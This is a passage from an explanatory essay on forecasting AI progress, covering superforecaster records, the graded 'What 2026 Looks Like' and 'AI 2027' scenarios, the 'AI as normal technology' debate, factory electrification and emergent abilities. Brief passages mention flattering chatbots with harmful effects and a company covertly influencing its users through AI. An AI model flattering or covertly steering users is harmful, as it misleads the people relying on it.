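The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about all new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The difference may be partly because hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines take years to build, whereas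 a better language model needs no new factory of its own.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that continued the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which favours both rules. Each group's median forecast was much more accurate than its individual forecasts, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the trend rule. These results support the part of Erdil's claim that is in favour of extrapolation. They don't test the other part, about tasks that AI can't do at all, because few of the 38 questions concerned such tasks.

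The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about risks by 2100, so short-run success doesn't show who is right about the long run. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that can pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The results of their forecasts on MATH and MMLU are only weak evidence for the earlier date.

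Forecasters seem to have some skill at predicting AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts and receive scores. The analysis compared their forecasts with a formula based only on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The smaller margin on AI could mean that AI is harder to predict, or that Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

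A more recent group, by contrast, overestimated AI's capabilities, though it underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people who tended to expect powerful AI soon, most of them fairly junior but with some experience of AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they expected the best system to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. They also expected leading AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned.

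Expectations have continued to rise since then. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in the summer of 2025 and again the next spring. In those nine months, both the experts and the superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. It is too early to tell whether the new estimates are more accurate. Forecasters who react properly to evidence should revise downwards about as often as upwards. A long run of upward revisions would therefore suggest that they had started too low and were adjusting too little each time, but these surveys show only one revision.

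### Forecasts that ran ahead of the machines

AI also has a long history of failed promises. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. It had none that year, though other companies' driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.

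Simon, Hinton and Musk all based their forecasts on existing machines. Simon had helped write programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, Hinton had seen neural networks classify images, and Musk's cars could already steer themselves on a motorway. All three took success at part of a job as a sign that the rest would soon follow, whereas the users of "prediction machines" had assumed that AI would be limited to the tasks it was doing at the time. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and a car that can drive itself for almost every mile can still need a driver for the remaining few. Musk was also selling the cars, so anchoring may have had little to do with the date he predicted.

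Hinton predicted that AI would come to read scans better than people do and that hospitals would need no new radiologists. The prediction about hospitals could fail even if the one about reading scans came true.

Such failures affect later forecasts. One reason Hadshar reports for expecting advanced AI to arrive late is the poor record of earlier predictions, including those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. This was a reasonable outside view, but the record concerned predictions of human-level AI, so it was of little use to the superforecasters in predicting how fast scores on MATH would rise.

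### Two scenarios and their marks

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He started with the world as it was, described the most plausible next year, and repeated this year by year until 2026. Collier (2026) went through the forecast with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo also used existing AI as his template. In 2021, language models predicted text well, and he thought the obvious next step was to train them to produce useful text, which would turn them into chatbots. He expected developers to then let the models write notes to themselves before answering, and later to have several models call on one another and check each other's work. Developers did all of this, under the names "chain of thought" and "agents". Kokotajlo says he was lucky to get the years nearly right. The important difference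 between his method and the "prediction machines" argument is that he asked what developers would build next from existing AI, rather than what firms would do with a cheaper version of it.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades Kokotajlo's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, of which 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. One of the nine predictions for 2022 was wrong, compared with five of the sixteen for 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's essay could take it for a slightly garbled history. However, the grades are one reader's judgments, and people are more likely to grade forecasts that seem to have done well. Nobody has graded the forgotten scenarios from 2021, so we can't tell how much of Kokotajlo's success was skill.

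His predictions about society were less accurate. He expected a flood of AI propaganda from 2024 and more censorship by AI, until political groups split off into separate versions of the internet. He told Collier that he basically missed on this, though he thinks the effect could be larger than it looks, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He expected companies to build new chip factories faster than they did, but he underestimated chatbot use. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he says the number is already in the billions.

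Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, conclude from this record that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects on society. They call Kokotajlo's technical predictions eerily accurate and say his social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction. One essay is weak evidence for such a general rule, and the number of chatbot users is an exception even within that essay. But propaganda and political division depend on what companies, parties and voters choose to do with AI, and a forecaster can learn little about those choices by studying a language model.

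Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, which leads to systems far more capable than people. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity changed in reality and in the scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

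The predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Investors valued it at $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. The headline figure also depends on the method of averaging. The project averaged across categories, whereas a plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, and the project thought this gave one subject too much weight.

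The worst result was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which came to 17% of the predicted pace. In comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland said they had since decided that AI was less helpful in early 2025 than they had thought when writing the scenario. They think the speed-up has grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. That is a fair explanation, but it also means they misjudged the AI of their own day, as the researchers of 2022 had.

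By August 2026 the grade had improved. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and uses 75% as a working figure. Part of the improvement may come from the graders' decision to drop the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. The biggest remaining error was the prediction that public attention to AI would rise, because the survey the graders had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They also see no sign that China has merged its AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power, as it did in the scenario by mid-2026. Both errors, like those in 2021, concern people and governments.

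Scoring *AI 2027* on pace assumes that events are following its scenario, only more slowly. It was also graded by the people who wrote it, and the predictions that made it famous concern dates that haven't arrived yet. As a reader of Second Thoughts objected, the story continues fairly normally until early 2027 and then leaps, so getting the normal part right doesn't make the leap more likely. Replying to a similar point in the article, Lifland said he expects a good deal of evidence before any leap, but that it will need careful interpretation.

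### Forecasting elections and changing minds

Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions about forecasting and persuasion. They think there are few real-world tasks in which people are so far from the best possible performance that AI can far outperform them, as it did in chess. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology repeats their prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when people work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

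Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting isn't like chess, where searching through more moves gives a decisive advantage. Forecasters need good data and training, and more computation can't eliminate all error. Scott Alexander replied that humans didn't evolve to excel at forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that by human ability they mean what people can do with their tools, including AI.

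That answer makes the prediction harder to refute, because better AI improves both sides of the comparison. If the human team may consult the best AI forecaster, AI can win only when the people make its forecasts worse. The prediction is easiest to test if "simple automated tools" means tools much weaker than that forecaster.

In a podcast episode, the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems and people predict real events. By its makers' account, one AI system has already matched the superforecasters there to within statistical error, which favours Cowen's forecast.

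A reader objected that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and that a crowd's median usually beats its individual members. The objection matters if we want to know whether AI is better than one good forecaster. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about teams, so the crowd is the right comparison for testing it.

Metaculus has run more direct contests, including four quarterly tournaments in which AI systems and its best forecasters answered the same questions about future events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that the people won every quarter by a large margin. In May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual AI system, although the systems were steadily improving.

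The prediction about forecasting had therefore survived as of May 2026. The prediction was that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better, so a tie on ForecastBench doesn't refute it. Neither contest matches the prediction exactly, since both include questions unrelated to geopolitics. If the systems keep improving at the present rate, the contests will soon test it properly.

AI can also change who makes forecasts, even if its forecasts are no more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system had read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five it answered 7% and gave its reasons. Nobody will know until 2040 whether that was a good forecast, but few people could get a team of superforecasters to consider the question.

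The claim about persuasion is harder to check against events. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the election manipulation many people expected from AI has not happened, but that some harmful effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Neither observation compares AI's persuasiveness with that of trained humans. Collier suggests that it is hard to change people's core political beliefs, in which case elections are a poor test of how persuasive AI is. Kokotajlo replied that a company trying to influence its users would do so in ways outsiders couldn't see.

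A test that matched the prediction would compare AI with professional salespeople at selling people something they would later regret buying, such as a bad insurance policy. Researchers could hardly run that test without harming participants, unless they kept the sums small and refunded the money afterwards.

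## Why expect AI to follow the path of earlier technologies?

Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are part of a larger argument that AI will change the world at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. They made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It is the strongest case for relying on precedent, but the word "normal" understates how much change they expect. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. In his slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does today. He adds that the internet took a few decades to reach that point,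 and that it destroyed some professions and helped most others but had only small effects on productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found it disappointing and took a new interest in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this strange, and explained why in a guide to their argument that appeared in AI as Normal Technology that September. Because they forecast slow effects either way, neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. The relevant evidence is how quickly people, firms and governments change the way they work. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look pretty much as it did in 2025.

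The core of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the technology, in places such as hospitals and courts, where a better model can't remove them. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who already agrees with it. They make a stronger claim, which is easier to dispute, when they explain what slows each step between the laboratory and the economy.

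### Four stages and their speed limits

**Invention** is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers slow it by crowding around popular ideas. They say the field neglected neural networks for decades and has spent most of the past decade on a single design, the transformer, despite its well-known limitations. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his 2025 reply to their essay for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander accepts that such conformity could hold AI research back one day but thinks the research is moving very fast now. Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold however fast methods improved.

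**Innovation** turns methods into products, such as a code editor that uses a language model. This is difficult because a model may be able to do something without doing it reliably. A model can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions. Making a model reliable may take years of real-world trials. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only hours of play against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies test in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

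Alexander objects that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. He concludes that self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs a great deal of data, and he sees no reason why future AI would need as much. But his objection doesn't address the time it takes to show that a car drives safely. We let a teenager drive after one short test because we know how millions of other new drivers have turned out. A company with a new kind of driver has to build that record from scratch, however quickly the car learned.

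**Adoption** is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. It happens at human speed, because people have to find out what the product is good for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. But such limits can disappear suddenly. When GPT-5 introduced a switch that chose the model automatically, the use of thinking models rose sharply, although users had learned nothing new.

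Safety is a more persistent limit on adoption. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor list about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or suffer, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques.

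**Diffusion** is the spread of a technology through the whole economy, along with the changes that firms, professions and governments make to use it well. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review each other's work, illustrates the stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Diffusion often requires people to act together, and institutions can resist it for a very long time. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the harm caused by the delay.

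Even when institutions change, the gains from AI may be limited. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the slow parts slow. They add that competition can offset the gains in law and scientific research. For example, if AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many motions, each side also has twice as many to answer.

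Narayanan and Kapoor name a cause of delay at each stage, and a critic can examine each cause, so they aren't anchoring in the sense of staying near a familiar number. To show that they are, the critic would have to look closely at why electricity took so long, find a cause that doesn't apply to AI, and show that they kept the resulting delay for AI anyway.

### What the factories had to rebuild

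By the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had spread so widely while productivity grew so slowly. The economic historian Paul David compared computers to dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. David (1989) suggested that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were to be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics". David (1990) pointed out that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's light bulb as David's own readers were from the first microprocessor.

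In factories of the time, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

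Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For the next decade or so, most owners who bought a motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned 1,200 looms this way, and work on the floor went on as before.

In the 1890s some firms began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. This let them stop one department without stopping the rest, and build workshops in separate wings. A few went further and put a motor on every machine, called unit drive. Most engineers advised against this at first. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive.

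The great advantage of unit drive was that it eliminated the shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy machinery, so firms could put up lighter buildings, often with a single storey.

Electrification is a good precedent for expecting AI to bring change slowly, but it doesn't suggest that the change will be small. Group drive typically cut factories' coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so this saved less than 1% of costs. The gains in output were much larger. An engineer who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 wrote that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts and probably describe the best cases. Even so, a forecaster in 1895 who counted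 only cost savings, as Acemoglu does for AI, would have missed most of the benefit.

American factories switched to electric motors very slowly. Motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78% in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compare these dates with productivity figures. For about three decades before 1919, factories' output grew less than 1% a year faster than their inputs of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. This surge began about 36 years after the first electric motor was used in a factory.

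David and Wright give several reasons for the delay. Old factories still worked, so it didn't pay to knock them down. Electricity was expensive until large regional power stations brought the price down during the First World War. Those stations required political changes that freed the power companies from control by individual towns. In the 1920s, when investment was booming, firms had reason to build new plants and could design them around unit drive from the start.

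Changes in the labour market also contributed to the surge, and they had little to do with electricity. More than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, until the war and then new laws stopped them. After 1920, the inflation-adjusted hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. A forecaster who uses the whole surge as a guide to AI's effects therefore credits electricity with gains that the labour market partly caused.

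The delay can also vary between countries. Britain began electrifying its factories later than the United States but did it faster, because it could copy methods that Americans had taken decades to work out, and it had caught up by the end of the 1930s. But faster diffusion did not guarantee a larger gain in productivity. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to only 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate.

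### Reading a productivity figure in the early years

Official statistics can also obscure a new technology's effects. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work of the other ninety. If the ninety produce only what they did before, output per employee falls by 10%, although the ten have created something valuable. National accounts mostly don't count such work as investment. When the redesign later raises output, the accounts record the gain without the investment that produced it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that statistics will understate productivity growth in the early years of a general-purpose technology and overstate it later, the dip and rise that give the curve its name. After correcting for the uncounted investment that went with computers and software, they put American productivity at the end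 of 2017 at 15.9% above the official level. For AI, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) had found effects that were "small but growing".

Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures could mean either that firms are reorganising around AI or that AI isn't doing much for them. David and Wright urged similar caution about computers. They thought history could show that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a productivity surge had to come, and certainly not when it would.

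So the electrical precedent can't support a forecast of "decades" by itself, and the causes of delay have to be compared one at a time. Some barely apply to AI. Firms don't have to demolish a building to use a chatbot or wait for a new product to reach their town. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, noting that people who adopted the internet in the 1990s waited years for cheaper computers and faster connections, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once. They conclude that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels dramatically faster because people must constantly decide whether to use something.

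Installing motors was the easier part of electrification. The large gains came after managers stopped treating the motor as a better steam engine and worked out how a factory could be arranged without drive shafts. Managers in offices and hospitals have to make similar discoveries about AI, and access to the technology isn't enough. This is a good reason to expect a delay, but a weaker reason to expect it to last 36 years.

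### Markets, bureaucracies and print

In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) draws on a different set of precedents, such as markets and bureaucracies. The paper builds on his work with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, in which the four describe large language models as cultural and social technologies. A market condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into prices, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest abroad without having heard of it. A bureaucracy similarly sorts people's complicated lives into categories and files. Farrell and his colleagues think language models now do for written and visual culture what markets do for the economy, and they suggest the effects may even be comparable with those of print on language.

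This gives another explanation for slow adoption, since technologies of this kind change who decides things and who benefits, and people fight over how to use them. Farrell also thinks the word "normal" understates how much the industrial revolution changed. He borrows Shalizi's half-joking claim that the Singularity (the runaway technological change of science fiction) has already happened, and that we call it the industrial revolution. In Farrell's version it is still going on, with electrification, computers and AI as successive stages.

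He complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. The comparison with markets and bureaucracies at least helps a forecaster decide what to examine, such as who controls the categories into which a model sorts people. It is much less useful for predicting when anything will happen, because nobody can derive a growth rate from the history of bureaucracy. It also fits some AI systems better than others. A model that summarises what people have written resembles a library or a press. The resemblance is weaker when developers reward a model for correct proofs, as they now do, because the model then learns from something besides the written record.

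### The boldest users

Alexander's main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. Before a hospital could use a sepsis tool, its medical director had to attend meetings, sign a multimillion-dollar contract, hire experts to connect the tool to the hospital's systems and send doctors for training. Even the boldest hospital is fairly cautious. But a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether the plan misses anything, and the hospital may never know. Because the chatbot is general and takes plain language, it fits into almost any job with little integration, much as a lawyer can consult a paralegal. Alexander concludes that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI is adopted, whatever the slowest institutions do.

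Alexander supports this with surveys from 2024 and 2025. One found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, which he, a doctor himself, thinks is about right. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. Others found that 62% of programmers used AI and that 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. He writes that all of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be.

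Narayanan and Kapoor read such surveys differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from the year before. The two surveys of doctors may not conflict, because "clinical decisions" covers much more than diagnosis. But one percentage point a year is much slower than the growth Alexander describes among lawyers.

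The boldest users of electricity didn't set the pace for American manufacturing as a whole. A mill in South Carolina chose electric group drive in 1893, and by 1901 engineers were trading stories of large gains, but productivity across the sector didn't surge until 1919. The boldest users affect a total such as national output only in proportion to their share of the economy.

Alexander answers that total use matters less to him than use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use AI and face little regulation, so few of the usual barriers apply to them. If their use of AI leads to much better AI, how the average firm uses it won't matter much, though the better AI might still face limits outside the laboratory. Alexander accepts that barriers are higher in industry, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories.

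This part of the dispute is about which outcome to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that American productivity will rise slowly, and Alexander could also be right that a few powerful users will change faster than anyone else can respond.

### Reach and changed production

Narayanan matches a kind of measurement to each of his stages. Benchmarks measure methods, and trials measure how much products help their users. Surveys measure early adoption, but only economic indicators show whether firms have adapted. Much of the argument about the speed of diffusion comes from treating surveys or user counts as economic indicators.

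Measured by number of users, AI has spread extremely fast. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people used the chatbot only occasionally. They add that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months but had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. They took this as a sign that the curious early adopters had already signed up. That slowdown did not last, if Kokotajlo is right that chatbots now have billions of regular users.

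The same 40% of adults used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, and the study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. This gain is a quarter of the share of hours at both ends of the range, so the estimate assumes that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive. On that assumption, AI would have to be used in a fifth of all working hours to raise labour productivity by 5%.

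Alexander doubts that hours of use are the right measure. He notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed retailing. He also mentions the American tariffs of April 2025, whose odd formula matched what popular chatbots recommended. The government denies that an AI produced the formula, but a single conversation would have been enough to produce it. His point is fair when applied to influence but less convincing for output, because an assistant that people use for a few minutes can't save them many hours of work.

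Revenue supports Alexander's view, because the leading AI companies earned far more in 2025 than forecasters had expected. Their customers presumably think AI is worth the money. But this spending is evidence of a change in production only if the customers then produce more or earn higher profits. The US Census Bureau's survey of firms has a similar limitation. It asks whether a business uses AI, so a business where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot gives the same answer as one where every department has reorganised its work.

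| Figure | What it counts | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of American adults (2024) | People who use generative AI at all | Reach |
| 79% of legal professionals (2024) | Members of a profession who use AI | Reach |
| About $20 billion a year (OpenAI, 2025) | What customers pay | Reach and demand |
| 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours (2024) | Time people spend using AI at work | Depth of use |
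| 30% of Microsoft's code (2025) | Code that AI wrote, according to the chief executive | Changed methods of work |
| 4% to 17% less time per task (METR) | Developers' speed with and without AI | Changed production in one job |

Programming is the best field for comparing the two kinds of figure because AI has advanced further there than almost anywhere else. Most programmers use AI, and it writes a large part of the code at some companies. Yet the time savings METR measured were modest, though probably understated. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in June 2026 that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. These figures fit the first claim, but the second is a forecast, which no current figure can establish.

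The companies' behaviour is some evidence that using AI in production takes more integration than using it for conversation. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work directly with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. This suggests that plain language isn't enough for such work. Alexander's account therefore fits the doctor using a private chatbot much better than it fits the farm.

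Most of these figures are from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how far AI has spread by late 2026. Hours of use at work seem the best measure to watch. Users and revenue can grow quickly while production stays the same, and the J-curve makes productivity statistics hard to interpret for years, but hours of use are less affected by both problems. Alexander is right about integration if hours rise steeply in ordinary firms that have not reorganised, but if they rise only where managers have redesigned the work, AI is following the path of the electric motor.

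### "Unless and until"

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what their framework assumes. In their April 2025 essay, they said it applied "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In the September guide, they repeated that it covered self-improving AI, but acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved this. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

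Under this condition, the history of electricity is a guide to AI only while AI keeps affecting the economy as earlier technologies did, so that history can't also be evidence that AI will keep doing so. A forecaster who adopts the framework therefore still needs a separate estimate of how likely a discontinuity is, because the four stages don't provide one. Narayanan does not concede that a discontinuity is coming, and in the same talk he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

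The condition also makes the framework harder to test, because its defenders could call any rapid change a discontinuity. Alexander expects AI to improve along a smooth curve that keeps getting steeper, so that change becomes very fast without any sudden jump. If that happened, Narayanan and Kapoor could say either that their framework had failed or that its condition no longer held. They could settle this in advance by saying how fast adoption would have to rise, without any AI having improved itself, for them to count it as evidence against the framework.

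## How does AI differ from ordinary software?

Economists compare AI with electricity, but most people think of it as software. Companies sell it by subscription, and it runs on the same computers as a spreadsheet. From years of using spreadsheets, people expect a program to do what its code specifies, to gain functions only when developers add them, to have faults that programmers can find and repair, and to act only when someone tells it to. Each of these expectations is partly true of AI, but each can distort a forecast where it is wrong.

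### One task, programmed and trained

Suppose a shop wants a computer to pick out complaints from its customers' emails. A programmer can write rules, such as marking any email that contains "refund", "broken" or "disappointed". The program will then wrongly mark a message that reads "I wasn't disappointed at all", so the programmer adds an exception. Anyone can find out why the program marked an email by looking up the rule.

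Training starts from examples instead. The shop's staff label 10,000 old emails as complaints or not complaints. A developer sets up a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that turns an email into a number between 0 and 1. The calculations depend on numbers called weights, which are random at first, so the network's first answers are useless. A training program measures how far the answers are from the staff's labels and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of repetitions, the network gives most complaints a number near 1 and most other emails a number near 0, including emails that weren't among the examples. It may well classify "I wasn't disappointed at all" correctly, but a developer who opens the network's file to find out why will see only weights.

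Language models learn to predict the next word in much the same way, but with billions of weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

In *AI is not software*, David Manheim concluded from this contrast that AI depends on software without being software, as a wedding photograph or a video meeting does. Readers objected that a computer running a model is executing code, and that most software contains data as well as instructions. In his follow-up, *Technologies and Terminology*, Manheim conceded that he had misstated the case and adopted a reader's comparison, that AI is software in something like the way a human being is chemistry. People are chemistry, but chemistry explains little about decisions such as changing jobs.

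The follow-up credits Abram Demski with a similar point about forecasting. Someone in the early days of computing who insisted that software was only hardware in a particular state would have been right, but wouldn't have foreseen that programming would become a profession. Calling AI "software" or a "prediction machine" can likewise be correct and still mislead a forecaster.

### Doing what the code specifies

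A computer runs a trained network as exactly as it runs a spreadsheet. If developers fix the input and the random settings, they can usually reproduce the output. But the code specifies only the arithmetic, so an engineer could read all of it without learning whether the model can answer questions in Persian.

Researchers can sometimes work out the method a network has learned. Barez and colleagues describe networks that learned to add numbers that start again from zero at a limit, as the hours do on a clock. Researchers analyzed the weights and found that the networks were adding using trigonometry, which nobody had taught them. These were small networks trained on one task, and nobody can yet explain everything a chatbot does in a similar way.

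A forecaster who expects AI to do only what programmers can specify will set its limits too low, as Frey and Osborne did in 2013. Treating AI like ordinary software can also make forecasts too high, because people trust software to be consistent. A program that adds three-digit numbers by carrying will also add forty-digit numbers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks with a single layer of calculations were perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed on the longer numbers. Someone who trusts AI as they trust other software may see it handle a hundred cases, assume it can handle the next one, and predict that firms will be able to rely on it sooner than they can.

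### Abilities that nobody planned

Ordinary software gains a function when someone decides to build it, so a company's development plan is a fair guide to the next version. Developers also plan some AI abilities, as when they train models to write programs or connect chatbots to search engines. But training on ordinary text has produced other abilities that nobody planned.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability **emergent** if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples. One is arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which was trained to predict text. The smaller versions got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right, but the version with 13 billion weights did much better. Four- and five-digit sums needed the largest version, with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that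 nobody could have predicted such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned the benchmark forecasts of 2021, thought we should expect more surprises of this kind. His *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) starts from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that changes in quantity can produce new and unexpected kinds of behaviour. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a little uranium does nothing special, but a large amount packed densely enough produces a nuclear reaction. Other changes are more gradual. In a small population nearly everyone has to farm or hunt, and specialised trades develop as the population grows.

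The uranium example depends on a threshold amount of material, called the critical mass. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, but in a small lump most of them escape. Above the critical mass, each split causes more than one further split on average, so the reaction sustains itself. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* adds that the reaction then runs much faster than the human actions that assembled the material.

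Someone who had only watched small lumps of uranium would have expected a large lump to do nothing, but physicists could estimate the critical mass in advance because they understood the mechanism. Nobody has a comparable theory of how large a language model must be before it can do a given task. The uranium example shows how extrapolation can fail, but we can't use it to determine whether AI has such a threshold or where it would be.

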